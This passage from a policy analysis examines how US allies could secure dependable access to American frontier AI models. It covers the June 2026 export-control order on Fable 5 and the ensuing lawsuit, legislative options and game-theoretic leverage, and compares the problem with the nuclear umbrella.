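The Harvard Law Review essay is more sceptical. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees the answer but not the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that a rival might train its own model on the answers to a vast number of questions. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of this practice, called distillation. The essay counters that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can reconstruct source code from it. It concludes that the possibility of distillation should not make answering questions a release either.

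The essay also considers whether the Treasury's sanctions powers would have been a better basis. Those powers cover some cloud services for Russia, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

The sceptical reading seems stronger for ordinary customers, but it would have helped an ally little in June. Anthropic obeyed within hours, as almost any company would when wilful violations of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison.

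Of the forms of access compared earlier, API access is the one Washington can stop fastest but has the weakest legal grounds to restrict. Its legal grounds are strongest for blocking the export of model weights, but it can do little once a copy is running on an ally's isolated machines. An ally that wants a local copy should therefore have export permission for the weights and later updates written into the original agreement.

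No published category now covers such a copy. BIS formally removed the Biden administration's control on model weights in November 2026, along with most of the rest of the Framework for AI Diffusion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The repeal may have made the rules less predictable for allies. The old rule had a written exception for trusted companies in top-tier countries, but a company today may learn of a restriction only when it receives a letter.

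### The lawsuit and the Remote Access Security Act

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also told the court that competitors' progress during the shutdown would permanently harm it, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

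Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful. Courts usually dismiss a case once the disputed order is withdrawn, though a plaintiff can argue that the government might repeat the action. Legion had some basis for that argument, because Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, quoted by DW, allowed Commerce to restore them if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments to deal with security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Allied users' access now depends partly on whether Anthropic keeps commitments that their governments are not party to.

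An allied government would find it harder to sue than Legion did. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency, so a plaintiff has to show that officials acted outside their powers altogether or violated the Constitution. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

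Even Anthropic, which has those rights, had mixed results in its separate dispute with the Pentagon. A California judge found that one exclusion was retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. A divided appeals court in Washington then accepted the Pentagon's security grounds for a second exclusion, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

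The Remote Access Security Act would make orders like the June directive easier to defend. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). It would extend export controls to the remote use of an item, not just its shipment, if officials determine that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The bill's supporters want to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips that they are not allowed to buy. But Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the House bill applies to goods, software and technology, so a later administration could try to use it to restrict remote access to models.

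The Senate version concentrates on cloud infrastructure and would leave more doubt about whether it covers models. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends widening its definition. The legislation was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), and does not appear to have become law since. Allies have reason to worry about the bill, but Congress could also use it to exempt them.

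### American orders at home and abroad

In November 2026 Commerce issued a rule to control remote use without waiting for Congress. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's summary gives a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. Data centres already above the threshold got 90 days to obtain a licence.

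An ally without Chinese customers loses little from this, but the rule shows that Washington can attach new conditions to chips a foreign buyer has already paid for. It also added a licence requirement for chip exports to five countries, including Singapore, exempting American-headquartered buyers there. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology the same month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so an understanding with Commerce alone might not have helped.

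Washington has more direct power over data centres that American companies run abroad, because it can give orders to the parent company. Merchant thinks contracts and Australian jurisdiction over local operations would give Canberra real ways to resist such an order, but wouldn't guarantee success. The operator would have to disobey one of the two governments, and having its headquarters and executives in the United States would make it harder to disobey Washington.

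The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the US government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and allocate domestic materials, services and facilities. The act protects a company from damages if complying makes it break another contract. If chips were scarce, a large Pentagon order for inference could displace a Japanese ministry's reserved capacity and leave the ministry with no claim against the provider. The act's main powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

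But the same act could also help an ally, because its definition of national defence includes military and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations. The Pentagon has security-of-supply arrangements with more than a dozen countries, including Australia, Japan and South Korea, that let a partner ask for its defence orders to be filled before commercial ones. These arrangements are not binding and do not cover ordinary business. Still, they already show how the United States could give an ally priority in a shortage, which is what an ally would need most under an output cap.

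### What could carry a guarantee

The table compares the main legal instruments on ordinary terms. Negotiators could improve on some of them.

| Instrument | Who can end it | Notice | Ally's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement or memorandum | Either government | None, unless the text provides for it | Diplomatic protest |
| Executive agreement | The president | As agreed, often six months or a year | Arbitration, if the agreement provides for it |
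| Statute | Congress by a new law; the president alone if the statute allows a waiver | The time it takes to pass a law, or none with a waiver | A US court, if the statute lets the ally sue |
| Ratified treaty | In practice, the president | As agreed, often six months or a year | Arbitration or an international court, if both sides have accepted it; US courts only in some cases |
| Contract with a company | The company under its terms; the US government can block performance | As agreed; none for a government order | Damages, unless the contract or the law excuses the company |

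Even a treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, may not last, because presidents have ended treaties on their own. Jimmy Carter gave a year's notice that he was ending the US defence treaty with Taiwan, and it expired at the start of 1980. Members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he had the power to end the treaty. Taiwan, whose factories any cap on chips would have to cover, might therefore doubt another US treaty. An ally may also be unable to enforce a treaty in American courts, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that some treaty obligations have no force there until Congress passes a law to carry them out.

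Congress can also override an agreement that a president wants to keep. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for India's Tarapur nuclear power station for 30 years. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress passed a law that made such exports conditional on international inspection of all a country's nuclear facilities. India refused, American supply ended after well under 20 years, and France took over in the early 1980s. India coped because another country could sell it the same fuel. An ally cut off from chips or frontier models under a cap might not find another supplier.

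A statute offers the best protection against an order like the one in June, because that order rested on powers that Congress had delegated and can take back. Congress could forbid BIS to send "is informed" letters affecting approved allied users without advance notice. To repeal that rule, a president would need majorities in both houses and would have to argue the case in public. Congress did something similar for NATO in December 2023, when it barred presidents from leaving the alliance without a new law or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A president might dispute whether Congress can impose that limit, but a restriction on export controls would be harder to challenge because the power to regulate foreign commerce plainly belongs to Congress. The statute would have to cover sanctions powers as well, or officials could reissue the same order under another law.

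A contract with an AI company can specify how much inference the ally gets and what the company pays if it fails to deliver, which no agreement between governments has done so far. An ally might want the US government to sign the contract too. But when the government breaches a contract, American courts generally award money instead of ordering it to perform, and money would not restart a hospital diagnostic system that had lost access. Courts also excuse the government when a general public measure, rather than one aimed at the contract, prevents it from performing.

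### Security exceptions and excuses for not delivering

The United States would almost certainly insist on a national security exception in any guarantee. World trade rules already contain one, which allows a country to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as an international emergency. The US government maintains that only the country invoking the exception can judge whether it applies. When World Trade Organization panels rejected the security justification for US steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, the government denied that they had the authority to rule on it.

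An exception on those terms would have covered the whole June directive. Allies probably cannot remove it, but they could narrow it. The text could require a specific threat involving the ally's own users, so that fear of Chinese intelligence would not justify cutting off a Danish hospital. It could also limit any restriction to the model and users concerned, and send disputes to a small panel of security-cleared officials from both countries. Washington might accept a panel that could only make recommendations, which would still give the ally a hearing that nobody had in June.

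A force majeure clause excuses a company from performing a contract because of events outside its control, usually including government orders. A provider that shut down a service in Tokyo because the US Commerce Department told it to would therefore owe nothing, even though the customer had bought protection against that event. The provider cannot sensibly promise to disobey the law, but it could promise to refund prepaid fees, keep older models running and help the customer move to another supplier.

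American sales law excuses a seller who cannot fill every order because of an unforeseen event or a government regulation, but it requires the seller to divide what remains fairly among its customers. That rule applies to goods, so it might help an ally that had ordered chips but probably not one that rented a model. A contract for inference could copy the rule. It should also state that a known output cap is not an unforeseen event, or the provider could use the cap as an excuse.

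### The AUKUS exemption

Merchant suggests a precedent from defence trade between the AUKUS partners, Australia, Britain and the United States. The United States has certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own, which makes Australia eligible for licence-free defence trade. Merchant argues that the United States could exempt Australia from controls on frontier models on the same basis of trust.

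American companies normally need a State Department licence to export anything on the US Munitions List, which covers military goods and know-how. In December 2023 Congress told the department to exempt Australia and Britain once it had certified their systems, and the exemption began on 1 September 2024. A company can now send a covered item without a licence if the item stays within the three countries and both sender and recipient have government approval. Australian and British recipients must apply to become "authorised users". Australia also had to create new offences for passing controlled technology to foreigners.

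The exemption does not cover some technologies, including certain missile and nuclear weapons items, and the State Department can revise the list of exclusions by regulation. An Australian company still needs American permission to pass an item on to Japan. The exemption also removes a legal obstacle to sales but does not oblige anyone to sell.

It could not cover Fable 5 as it stands, because general-purpose commercial models come under Commerce's regulations, not the munitions list. Commerce gave Australia and Britain similar treatment for the goods it regulates in April 2024, when it dropped most of the licence requirements in its published lists for both countries. The June directive still applied to Australians and Britons because an "is informed" letter does not depend on those lists. An AI exemption that only declared Australia a trusted destination would have the same flaw, so it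 would also have to restrict the letters.

The system of authorised users could work well for model weights kept on guarded machines, where a few dozen cleared people might handle the model, and reasonably well for banks and power companies that already vet their staff. Registering every Australian who uses an AI model at work would be impractical, so a country-wide exemption with checks by the provider makes more sense for ordinary users.

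In June, Commerce improvised something like an authorised-user list when an annex to its letter named the American organisations that could regain access to Mythos 5 (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). An AUKUS-style statute could put vetted allied organisations on such a list before a crisis and require a reason for removing them.

### June 2026 with a better law

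If Congress had passed such a statute before Fable 5 came out, it might have required the US government to give allied governments 30 days' notice before restricting their approved users, along with written reasons that officials with security clearances could read. In an emergency, the president could have acted without notice, but the order would have expired after 14 days unless he personally renewed it and explained why to Congress.

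With a firm 30-day notice period, approved allied users would never have lost access, because Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days. But officials would surely have claimed an emergency, and the models would still have become unavailable on 12 June. The order would then have expired on 26 June, the day Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for selected American organisations. To keep allied users out any longer, Trump would have had to sign the decision himself and explain to Congress why a vetted British bank posed a greater risk than an American one.

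That is a real improvement for a government that needs to know whom to call and how long its hospitals must manage on an older model. But the statute could not have supplied chips in a shortage or stopped the informal request that delayed GPT-5.6, because a court has no order to review when a request is informal. An ally can guard against that kind of pressure only if the US government would lose something by applying it.

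## What would make it costly for Washington to withdraw access?

No American law can make a guarantee of access permanent, so the guarantee will last only while the US government expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a June 2026 workshop, reports that other countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner. It concludes that without that trust, American assurances matter less than the leverage each side has over the other.

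### What Washington could gain

Computing power is the most direct gain. Selling one more licence for ordinary software costs the seller almost nothing, so the seller has good reason to serve foreigners too. But every extra request to a frontier model, as Leicht explains in *Cut Off*, takes up chips that could have served somebody else. Leading developers have repeatedly run short of capacity, and Anthropic has sought deals to use other companies' data centres, including one with its rival xAI. Better software only partly relieves the shortage, because it makes last year's abilities cheap while the newest ones, by Leicht's account, have been getting more expensive for years.

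American customers may also demand priority. Supporters of the proposed GAIN Act wanted to give Americans first refusal on American chips, and Leicht thinks the same idea could return for the output of AI models. Under an output cap, an administration could break its promise to an ally without any ill will, just by putting a hospital in Ohio ahead of one in Norway.

Washington could also gain secrecy by withdrawing access. A new model may find software flaws that the National Security Agency would like to exploit before foreigners repair them. Having fewer foreign users would reduce the chances for distillation. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* adds that a government expecting AI to decide a military contest would guard its systems even from third countries, to limit what its adversary could learn.

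Washington can also gain bargaining power by threatening to withdraw access, without actually cutting anyone off. Leicht notes that the Trump administration has broken deadlocks in trade talks by threatening to withhold intelligence, and he is sure that some administration would eventually use frontier models in the same way. In Reed's summary of an interview with Leicht, the dominant power might want a country's land or a military base, and a country without economic leverage could do very little about it. An ally could therefore have uninterrupted access for a decade and still have to make major concessions to keep it.

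### What Washington could lose

If Washington withdrew access, American companies would lose foreign sales, which could be very large. The research group Forethought expects most of the economic value from AI to arise outside the United States, because most of the other inputs AI needs are there. It advises middle powers to adopt AI heavily, so that cutting them off would cost the AI companies more, and to invest in those companies.

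Heavy adoption makes customers more dependent on the supplier. A bank that has rebuilt its operations around an American model would suffer far more from a cutoff than the model's developer would from losing one bank. When chips are scarce, the developer also loses little revenue by dropping a foreign customer, because other buyers are waiting for them. Leicht concludes that being an interested buyer gives a country much less leverage than it did in the software trade.

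Commercial losses may not deter a government that regards AI as a weapon. Leicht argued in *A roadmap for AI middle powers* that economic incentives are enough only while AI remains mainly civilian. Once countries need near-frontier models for their defence, they also need leverage that national security officials care about. For many US allies, that leverage is their cooperation on export controls, intelligence and chip production.

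A breach would also make other customers wary. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that a US government that overstepped in its dealings with AI companies would erode international trust in American technology. Some customers would turn to China. As Leicht points out in *The Awareness Gap*, China could offer to build AI infrastructure for countries that had failed to secure any, tying them to Chinese systems.

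This last deterrent protects close allies least. Merchant considers China an unrealistic source of AI for Australia's most important uses, because of security concerns and Australia's alignment with the United States. American officials know this. Indonesia can plausibly threaten to buy from Huawei instead, but Australia can't, so Washington risks less by treating Australia badly.

### A promise as a repeated game

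A simple model from game theory shows how these gains and losses combine. Suppose that breaking the promise gives Washington a one-time gain G and costs it L every year from the following year onwards. Washington counts a cost next year as only a fraction d of the same cost today, a cost in two years as d², and so on. The total cost is L × (d + d² + d³ + ...), which equals L × d/(1 − d). Washington therefore keeps its promise as long as

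G ≤ L × d/(1 − d).

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. With a yearly loss of L = 3 and d = 0.8, the limit is 3 × 0.8/0.2 = 12, so Washington keeps its promise even though breaking it would gain 10. If d falls to 0.7, the limit drops to 7 and Washington breaks its promise, although the gain and the yearly loss are the same.

The weight d reflects both Washington's patience and how likely it thinks the relationship is to still matter next year. A president about to leave office may act on a much lower d than the officials who negotiated the guarantee, because the next president will bear most of the consequences.

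A cap on chip output could lead Washington to break its promise even if d stayed the same. Demand for AI would keep rising while the supply of new chips could not, so computing power could become more valuable. If its value rose by 50%, and computing power was what Washington stood to gain, G would rise from 10 to 15. At d = 0.8 the limit on G is still 12, so the promise would no longer hold. For it to hold again, the yearly loss would have to rise from 3 to 3.75.

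The model also assumes that allies would never stop punishing Washington, which makes deterrence look stronger. If they went back to normal after five years, the total cost in the original case would fall from 12 to about 8, and Washington would come out ahead by withdrawing access for a gain of 10. Allies would have to keep up the punishment for nine years to deter withdrawal. Germany and the EU joined Pax Silica in the same month as the Fable 5 order. That order broke no promise, but their response does not suggest that they would punish Washington for nine years.

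Allies also have to notice a breach before they can punish it. A provider might quietly serve foreign users more slowly. Suppose that doing so yielded a gain of 2, and that the ally had a one-in-ten chance of proving it and imposing the full penalty of 12. The expected penalty would be 1.2, so cheating would still be worthwhile. To detect this, an ally would need to measure the speed, quantity and version of the models it received, and would need comparable figures for American customers.

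### What allies hold in the supply chain

The yearly loss L depends heavily on what the ally supplies. Merchant proposes three tests for whether an asset gives its owner leverage. The asset must be critical, meaning that the rest of the AI supply chain cannot work without it. It must also be hard to replace through a redesign, and scarce, with few other sources available or expected. She applies the tests to Australia, and the table extends them to other allies.

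| Asset | Main allied holder | Critical? | Hard to replace? | Scarce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography | Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Yes, ASML is the only supplier |
| Chip fabrication | Taiwan | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less so as American factories open |
| Memory for AI chips | South Korea | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though the American firm Micron also makes it |
| Processed minerals | Australia, for a few | Yes | In the near term | Only if buyers avoid China |
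| Energy and ordinary data centre sites | Canada, Norway and others | While power is short | No | No |
| Trusted sites for frontier training | Australia or Canada, potentially | While power is short at home | Once built | Fairly |

Lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, give allies the most leverage against a withdrawal of access. *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell, 2026) quotes an article describing how lasers in the most advanced machines hit droplets of molten tin sixty thousand times a second. Getting this to work even once took decades of research.

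Yet the Substack writer guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, judges that ASML gave the Netherlands almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls and instead attracted more American pressure. The United States could retaliate through defence, trade and the financial system, and the Netherlands had no comparable answer. ASML also makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California. Merchant's tests of how much an ally could hurt the United States leave out how much damage the United States could do in return.

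Minerals give Australia a more modest bargaining position. Merchant reports that China processes about 90% of the world's rare earths and produces 98% of its gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors. Australian supplies are valuable to a buyer that fears China will ban exports or push prices low enough to bankrupt other producers. But she finds only one case, the magnet metals neodymium and praseodymium, where Australia's projected share of supply outside China is large enough to bargain with. Gallium could become another if Australia built a second refinery.

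Ordinary data centres give a host country less leverage, because so many countries want them. American cloud companies have disclosed commitments of about $36 billion in India, $18 billion in Japan and $16.5 billion in Australia. Merchant would rather Australia hosted the training of American frontier models. A new data centre in Virginia can wait four to seven years for a grid connection, and few countries combine spare land and energy with Australia's record of hosting secret American facilities. A company could not easily move a training cluster once it had been installed there.

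She also suggests that Australia could make itself useful by testing models for national security risks. Britain's experience is discouraging because its AI Security Institute has far more money than its Australian counterpart and still lost its early access in September 2026.

An ally can also lose an asset through neglect. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls Britain's failure to keep DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for over $500 million, a major strategic loss. It says governments should be able to block such sales, and to trade specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access. The United Arab Emirates has similarly used its capital and energy to obtain advanced American models. But the paper describes such alignment as a bet that the superpower will remain willing and able to provide access.

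### Does leverage need a threat?

Merchant thinks a close ally should not threaten to withhold anything. A country that plays the United States and China against each other needs a credible threat, but Australia's assets are valuable to Washington partly because Australia is reliable, and a threat would damage that reliability. She instead proposes "cooperative leverage", in which Australia makes itself so useful that Washington has its own reasons to keep it well supplied.

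Her main precedent is AUKUS, through which Australia gets American defence technology without having threatened to expel American forces. The precedent is weaker where the technology is scarce. Australia is not due to receive its first American nuclear-powered submarine until the 2030s, and under a 2023 US law the president must first certify that the transfer will not degrade America's own undersea capabilities. A similar clause in an AI agreement would excuse Washington for withholding access to protect its own capabilities, which is the breach an ally under a cap would have most reason to fear.

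Cooperative leverage also has a logical problem. If Australia promises to keep supplying minerals whatever happens, Washington loses no minerals by cutting off Australia's access to US AI, so the minerals add nothing to L. Supplying them would still earn Australia goodwill, which has some value. Goodwill probably helped Britain's testers regain their access, but it had not stopped the White House from excluding them.

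An ally can avoid having to make threats if withdrawing access automatically imposes a cost. Leicht proposes that allies offer American data centre companies cheap or guaranteed energy in return for a contractual right to frontier models. A company that broke the contract would lose the electricity for its data centre. If the US government ordered the cutoff, the companies would lobby against it to protect their investments. Having that support in Washington seems to make this the most practical form of leverage for an ally without chip factories. The companies would have less reason to lobby under a cap, because they could move their scarce chips to Texas and sell the capacity there.

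Open threats may work only once, because Stanford FSI warns that customers will look for other suppliers after a country uses its leverage or even threatens to. Farrell objects more broadly that all countries become less secure when each tries to exploit its chokepoints. South Korea, for example, could withhold memory chips from American companies, but its chip factories depend on Dutch machines and American software.

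Guywj recommends that allies pool their assets instead. He cites an outline by Judith Dada that combines Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese chip-making equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. The group could withstand American retaliation better than any member alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can keep some freedom of choice by acting together, though none can match the United States or China.

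Even mild solidarity among allies would help. In the example with G = 15, the promise to one ally failed because that ally could impose a yearly loss of only 3. If four other allies each added 0.25 to that loss, the total would be 4 and the limit would be 16, which is above G, so Washington would keep its promise. But Washington could offer one of the four a better deal to stay out, and Guywj accepts that the United States might pick off members this way. A written commitment to respond together would make that harder, especially if the allies signed it before any of them was in trouble.

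### Would a cap strengthen the chip makers?

A cap on chip production would make chips scarcer, but it would also weaken the leverage a country that makes them gets from being able to stop production. While output is growing fast, the newest chips make up most of the stock. Without the chips made in 2025, the world would have had about two-thirds less computing power. Under the illustrative cap, with chips lasting five years, the stock would eventually settle at five years' output. A year's production would then be only one-fifth of the total, and American companies could survive an interruption much more easily.

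A chip-making ally would gain a different kind of leverage, because Washington would need its help to enforce the cap. Taiwan or South Korea could refuse entry to inspectors or stop reporting what its factories made. Either step would be dangerous, since China would presumably be a party to the cap too, and both powers might punish the ally. The ally might also hesitate to wreck the cap if it wanted one for its own safety. But Washington could not rule out such a response, and it would have little reason to antagonize a country that hosts inspectors.

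The next table illustrates the difference this makes with invented numbers, using d = 0.8 throughout. American companies lose no revenue under the cap because they can sell the same capacity to someone else. The loss to Chinese competitors halves because a global cap would limit Chinese chips too.

| | Any ally, no cap | Chip-making ally, cap | Other ally, cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss of export revenue | 1 | 0 | 0 |
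| Yearly loss of allied cooperation | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Yearly loss to Chinese competitors | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total yearly loss, L | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Largest gain Washington resists | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Gain from breaking the promise, G | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Does the promise hold? | Yes | Yes | No |

Different numbers would change the results, but the split between allies is plausible. A cap could make a guarantee to South Korea more dependable and the same guarantee to Portugal nearly worthless. Australia's position would be closer to Portugal's. If chip output stopped growing, demand for the minerals used in chips would level off, and Australia's spare electricity would attract fewer concessions. Countries without chip factories would therefore benefit from negotiating jointly with countries that have them, before those countries settle for separate guarantees.

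### If the factories move to America

The chip makers' advantage might not last. TSMC already produces advanced chips in Arizona, and the US government wants more production at home. Under a cap on chip production, each chip made in Arizona would replace one made elsewhere instead of adding to the total, so Washington could reduce its dependence on Taiwan just by choosing where the permitted chips are made.

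Suppose that the yearly loss from betraying a chip-making ally starts at 4.5 but shrinks by a fraction s each year as production moves. The largest gain that Washington resists becomes

L × d/(1 − d × (1 − s)).

With d = 0.8 and s = 5%, the limit starts at exactly 15, so the promise holds at first but fails a year later. With s = 2%, the limit starts at 16.7 and drops below 15 in the sixth year. Any steady decline would eventually break the promise if the gain stayed the same. The ally can foresee this, and so can anyone deciding whether to build a hospital system or an air defence network on American models.

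Lithography would lose its importance more slowly than fabrication, because a chip factory in Arizona would still need Dutch machines, spare parts and technicians. ASML would sell fewer new machines if chip output stopped growing, but its maintenance work would continue. South Korea's position in memory chips depends on how quickly Micron and other producers in the United States could replace South Korean output.

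A chip-making ally could ask for the cap to fix each country's share of production as well as the world total. That would slow the decline, though Washington would resist giving up the right to move factories home. The ally could also insist on getting the most durable benefits early. Chips already installed on its soil and a current copy of a model's weights would remain useful after the ally lost its bargaining power, whereas a promise of API access in ten years would depend on leverage it might no longer have.

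### Four futures for a guarantee

How much a guarantee is worth also depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes four scenarios, called "Chokepoint World", "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". They differ in how quickly frontier AI improves and in the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives.

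In Chokepoint World, AI advances quickly and there is a large gap between the leading developers and everyone else. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy, large amounts of computing power bring dramatic improvements, and developers find ways to prevent distillation. The United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls. Winter-Levy expects American security agencies to push for tighter limits as models gain stronger cyber and military abilities. The public could lose access to the most powerful systems, while allies might lobby for a special tier of access, particularly for their government agencies.

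A guarantee would matter most in this world, because an excluded ally would have no good substitute and would fall further behind each month. It would also be least likely to survive, because secrecy and computing power would both be worth more to Washington, which raises G. Officials who expected a few years' lead to settle the contest with China might also care little about allied goodwill afterwards, which lowers d. Allies could do much to restrain Washington only if they controlled something it needed during those few years.

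If progress were slow but the gap large, an ally would still want a guarantee. Washington would have less reason to break it, since a few months' exclusive use of a model would give it less of an advantage and both governments could expect to need each other for a long time. If progress were fast and the gap small, the ally could replace an American model with an open-weight one fairly soon, and its main problem would be putting new systems to work quickly enough. A guarantee would matter least, and be easiest to keep, if progress were slow and the gap small.

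An output cap would complicate all four cases. It would probably slow progress, making Chokepoint World less likely. But open-weight models also need chips, so a small gap between models would not help an ally that had nothing to run them on. Under a cap, a promise of computing power would be valuable even in futures where a promise of access to a particular model was not. In every case, though, scarcity would give Washington a reason to break its promise of computing power.

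Winter-Levy advises governments to seek leverage in the supply chain before they know which future is coming, because that leverage would help in almost every scenario, and most of all in the dangerous ones. The article's model is Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s, a big bet that paid off. A country starting from nothing under an output cap could hardly repeat it, since its first factory would need a share of the capped output that another country already held.

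## How far does the comparison with the nuclear umbrella hold?

Since the early 1950s the United States has promised to defend certain allies with its nuclear weapons, and more than 30 countries now rely on that promise. Only two NATO allies, Britain and France, built their own arsenals, although several others had the money and scientists to do so. This success is a poor guide to whether guaranteed access could replace sovereign AI, because the promise concerns a war that has never happened, while people use AI at work every day. American supplies of reactor fuel in the 1970s are a closer but less encouraging comparison.

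### How the umbrella is meant to work

The nuclear umbrella, which strategists call extended deterrence, is meant to stop enemies from attacking allies such as South Korea because an attack might bring American nuclear retaliation. South Korea then has less need for its own bomb. Rühle (2026), in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that this promise did more to keep many wealthy countries from acquiring nuclear weapons than the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most states agreed not to acquire them. West Germany signed that treaty in 1969 only on condition that American protection continued.

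Allies have never been sure that the US would use nuclear weapons to defend them. A president who did so to save Hamburg would have invited a Soviet strike on New York. Rühle, who spent over 30 years on NATO's staff, concedes that no president would agree to trade New York for an allied city. But he argues that Washington has only promised not to rule out a nuclear response, and that an enemy cannot safely ignore even a small chance of one. Allies are harder to satisfy. Sukin, in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, quotes Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister in the late 1960s, who reckoned that American retaliation had to be only 5% credible to deter the Russians but 95% credible to reassure the Europeans.

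The United States tried to reassure its allies with forces they could see, stationing troops in Europe and Asia and placing nuclear bombs in Europe for allied aircraft to carry in wartime. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, argues that allies value the troops more than the bombs. In 1977 South Korea had a defence treaty with the United States and American nuclear weapons on its soil, yet one of its nuclear scientists asked the US ambassador for the same umbrella that Japan had. Jimmy Carter's plan to withdraw American ground troops had evidently shaken South Korea's confidence.

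China, Russia and countries in the Global South have criticised the nuclear guarantees, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026), and critics call NATO's sharing of nuclear bombs covert proliferation. China could make a similar complaint if an output cap were in force and the United States installed its best models on guarded machines in Seoul.

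### Does the promise stop allies from building bombs?

*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines a statistical comparison of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. It finds that countries with a security guarantee were significantly less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Earlier studies had disagreed, and some had found no effect. *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Gartzke and Kroenig, 2014) attributes the clearer result to better data and a careful check of why the earlier studies conflicted.

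Statistics on whether US guarantees stop allies from building nuclear weapons are hard to interpret, because Washington tends to protect countries in danger, which are also the countries most tempted to build them. Simply comparing countries with and without guarantees can therefore make guarantees look less effective than they are.

In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) argues that US protection alone was not enough to stop allies from seeking nuclear weapons. His main case is West Germany between 1954 and 1969. It had a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops, and US nuclear weapons to which its own soldiers had physical access. Its leaders were still interested in a bomb because they could not be sure what a later president would do. On Gerzhoy's account, they gave up only when Washington threatened to withdraw its military protection and promised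 to keep it if they complied.

West Germany was not unusual, since by Gerzhoy's count 12 of 27 countries under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War (Miller 2016, *Article Review 50*). Miller finds Gerzhoy's argument convincing but asks how much reassurance an ally needs. West German interest in nuclear weapons revived when the Johnson administration dropped its plan for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear force, which suggests that troops and consultation had not been enough.

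Lanoszka is more sceptical about the threats. An ally that wants a bomb because it fears abandonment will hardly feel safer when its protector threatens to abandon it, and he thinks domestic politics explains West Germany's signature better than the threats do. He also considers the statistical evidence mixed, citing a test in which alliances were only weakly linked to proliferation. He thinks a guarantee works best before an ally starts a weapons programme, and that after that Washington's best lever is the ally's economic and technological dependence. American pressure stopped South Korea's programme in the mid-1970s, but the country was still breaking inspection rules in the early 1980s.

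Sukin tested whether a strong guarantee might backfire. In 2021 she asked 1,233 people in Britain to imagine a Russian attack on a NATO country. Among those who read that the United States would very probably respond with nuclear weapons, 36% approved of more spending on British nuclear weapons. The figure was 33% among those who read that a nuclear response was unlikely, and 30% among those who read that a response with conventional bombs was likely. She suggests that people feared an American escalation and wanted more British influence over it. The differences are small and only weakly significant, and Britain already had a nuclear arsenal, so the study is weak evidence about an ally deciding whether to build its first bomb. Still, it gives little support to the idea that a credible promise automatically reduces an ally's desire for its own capability.

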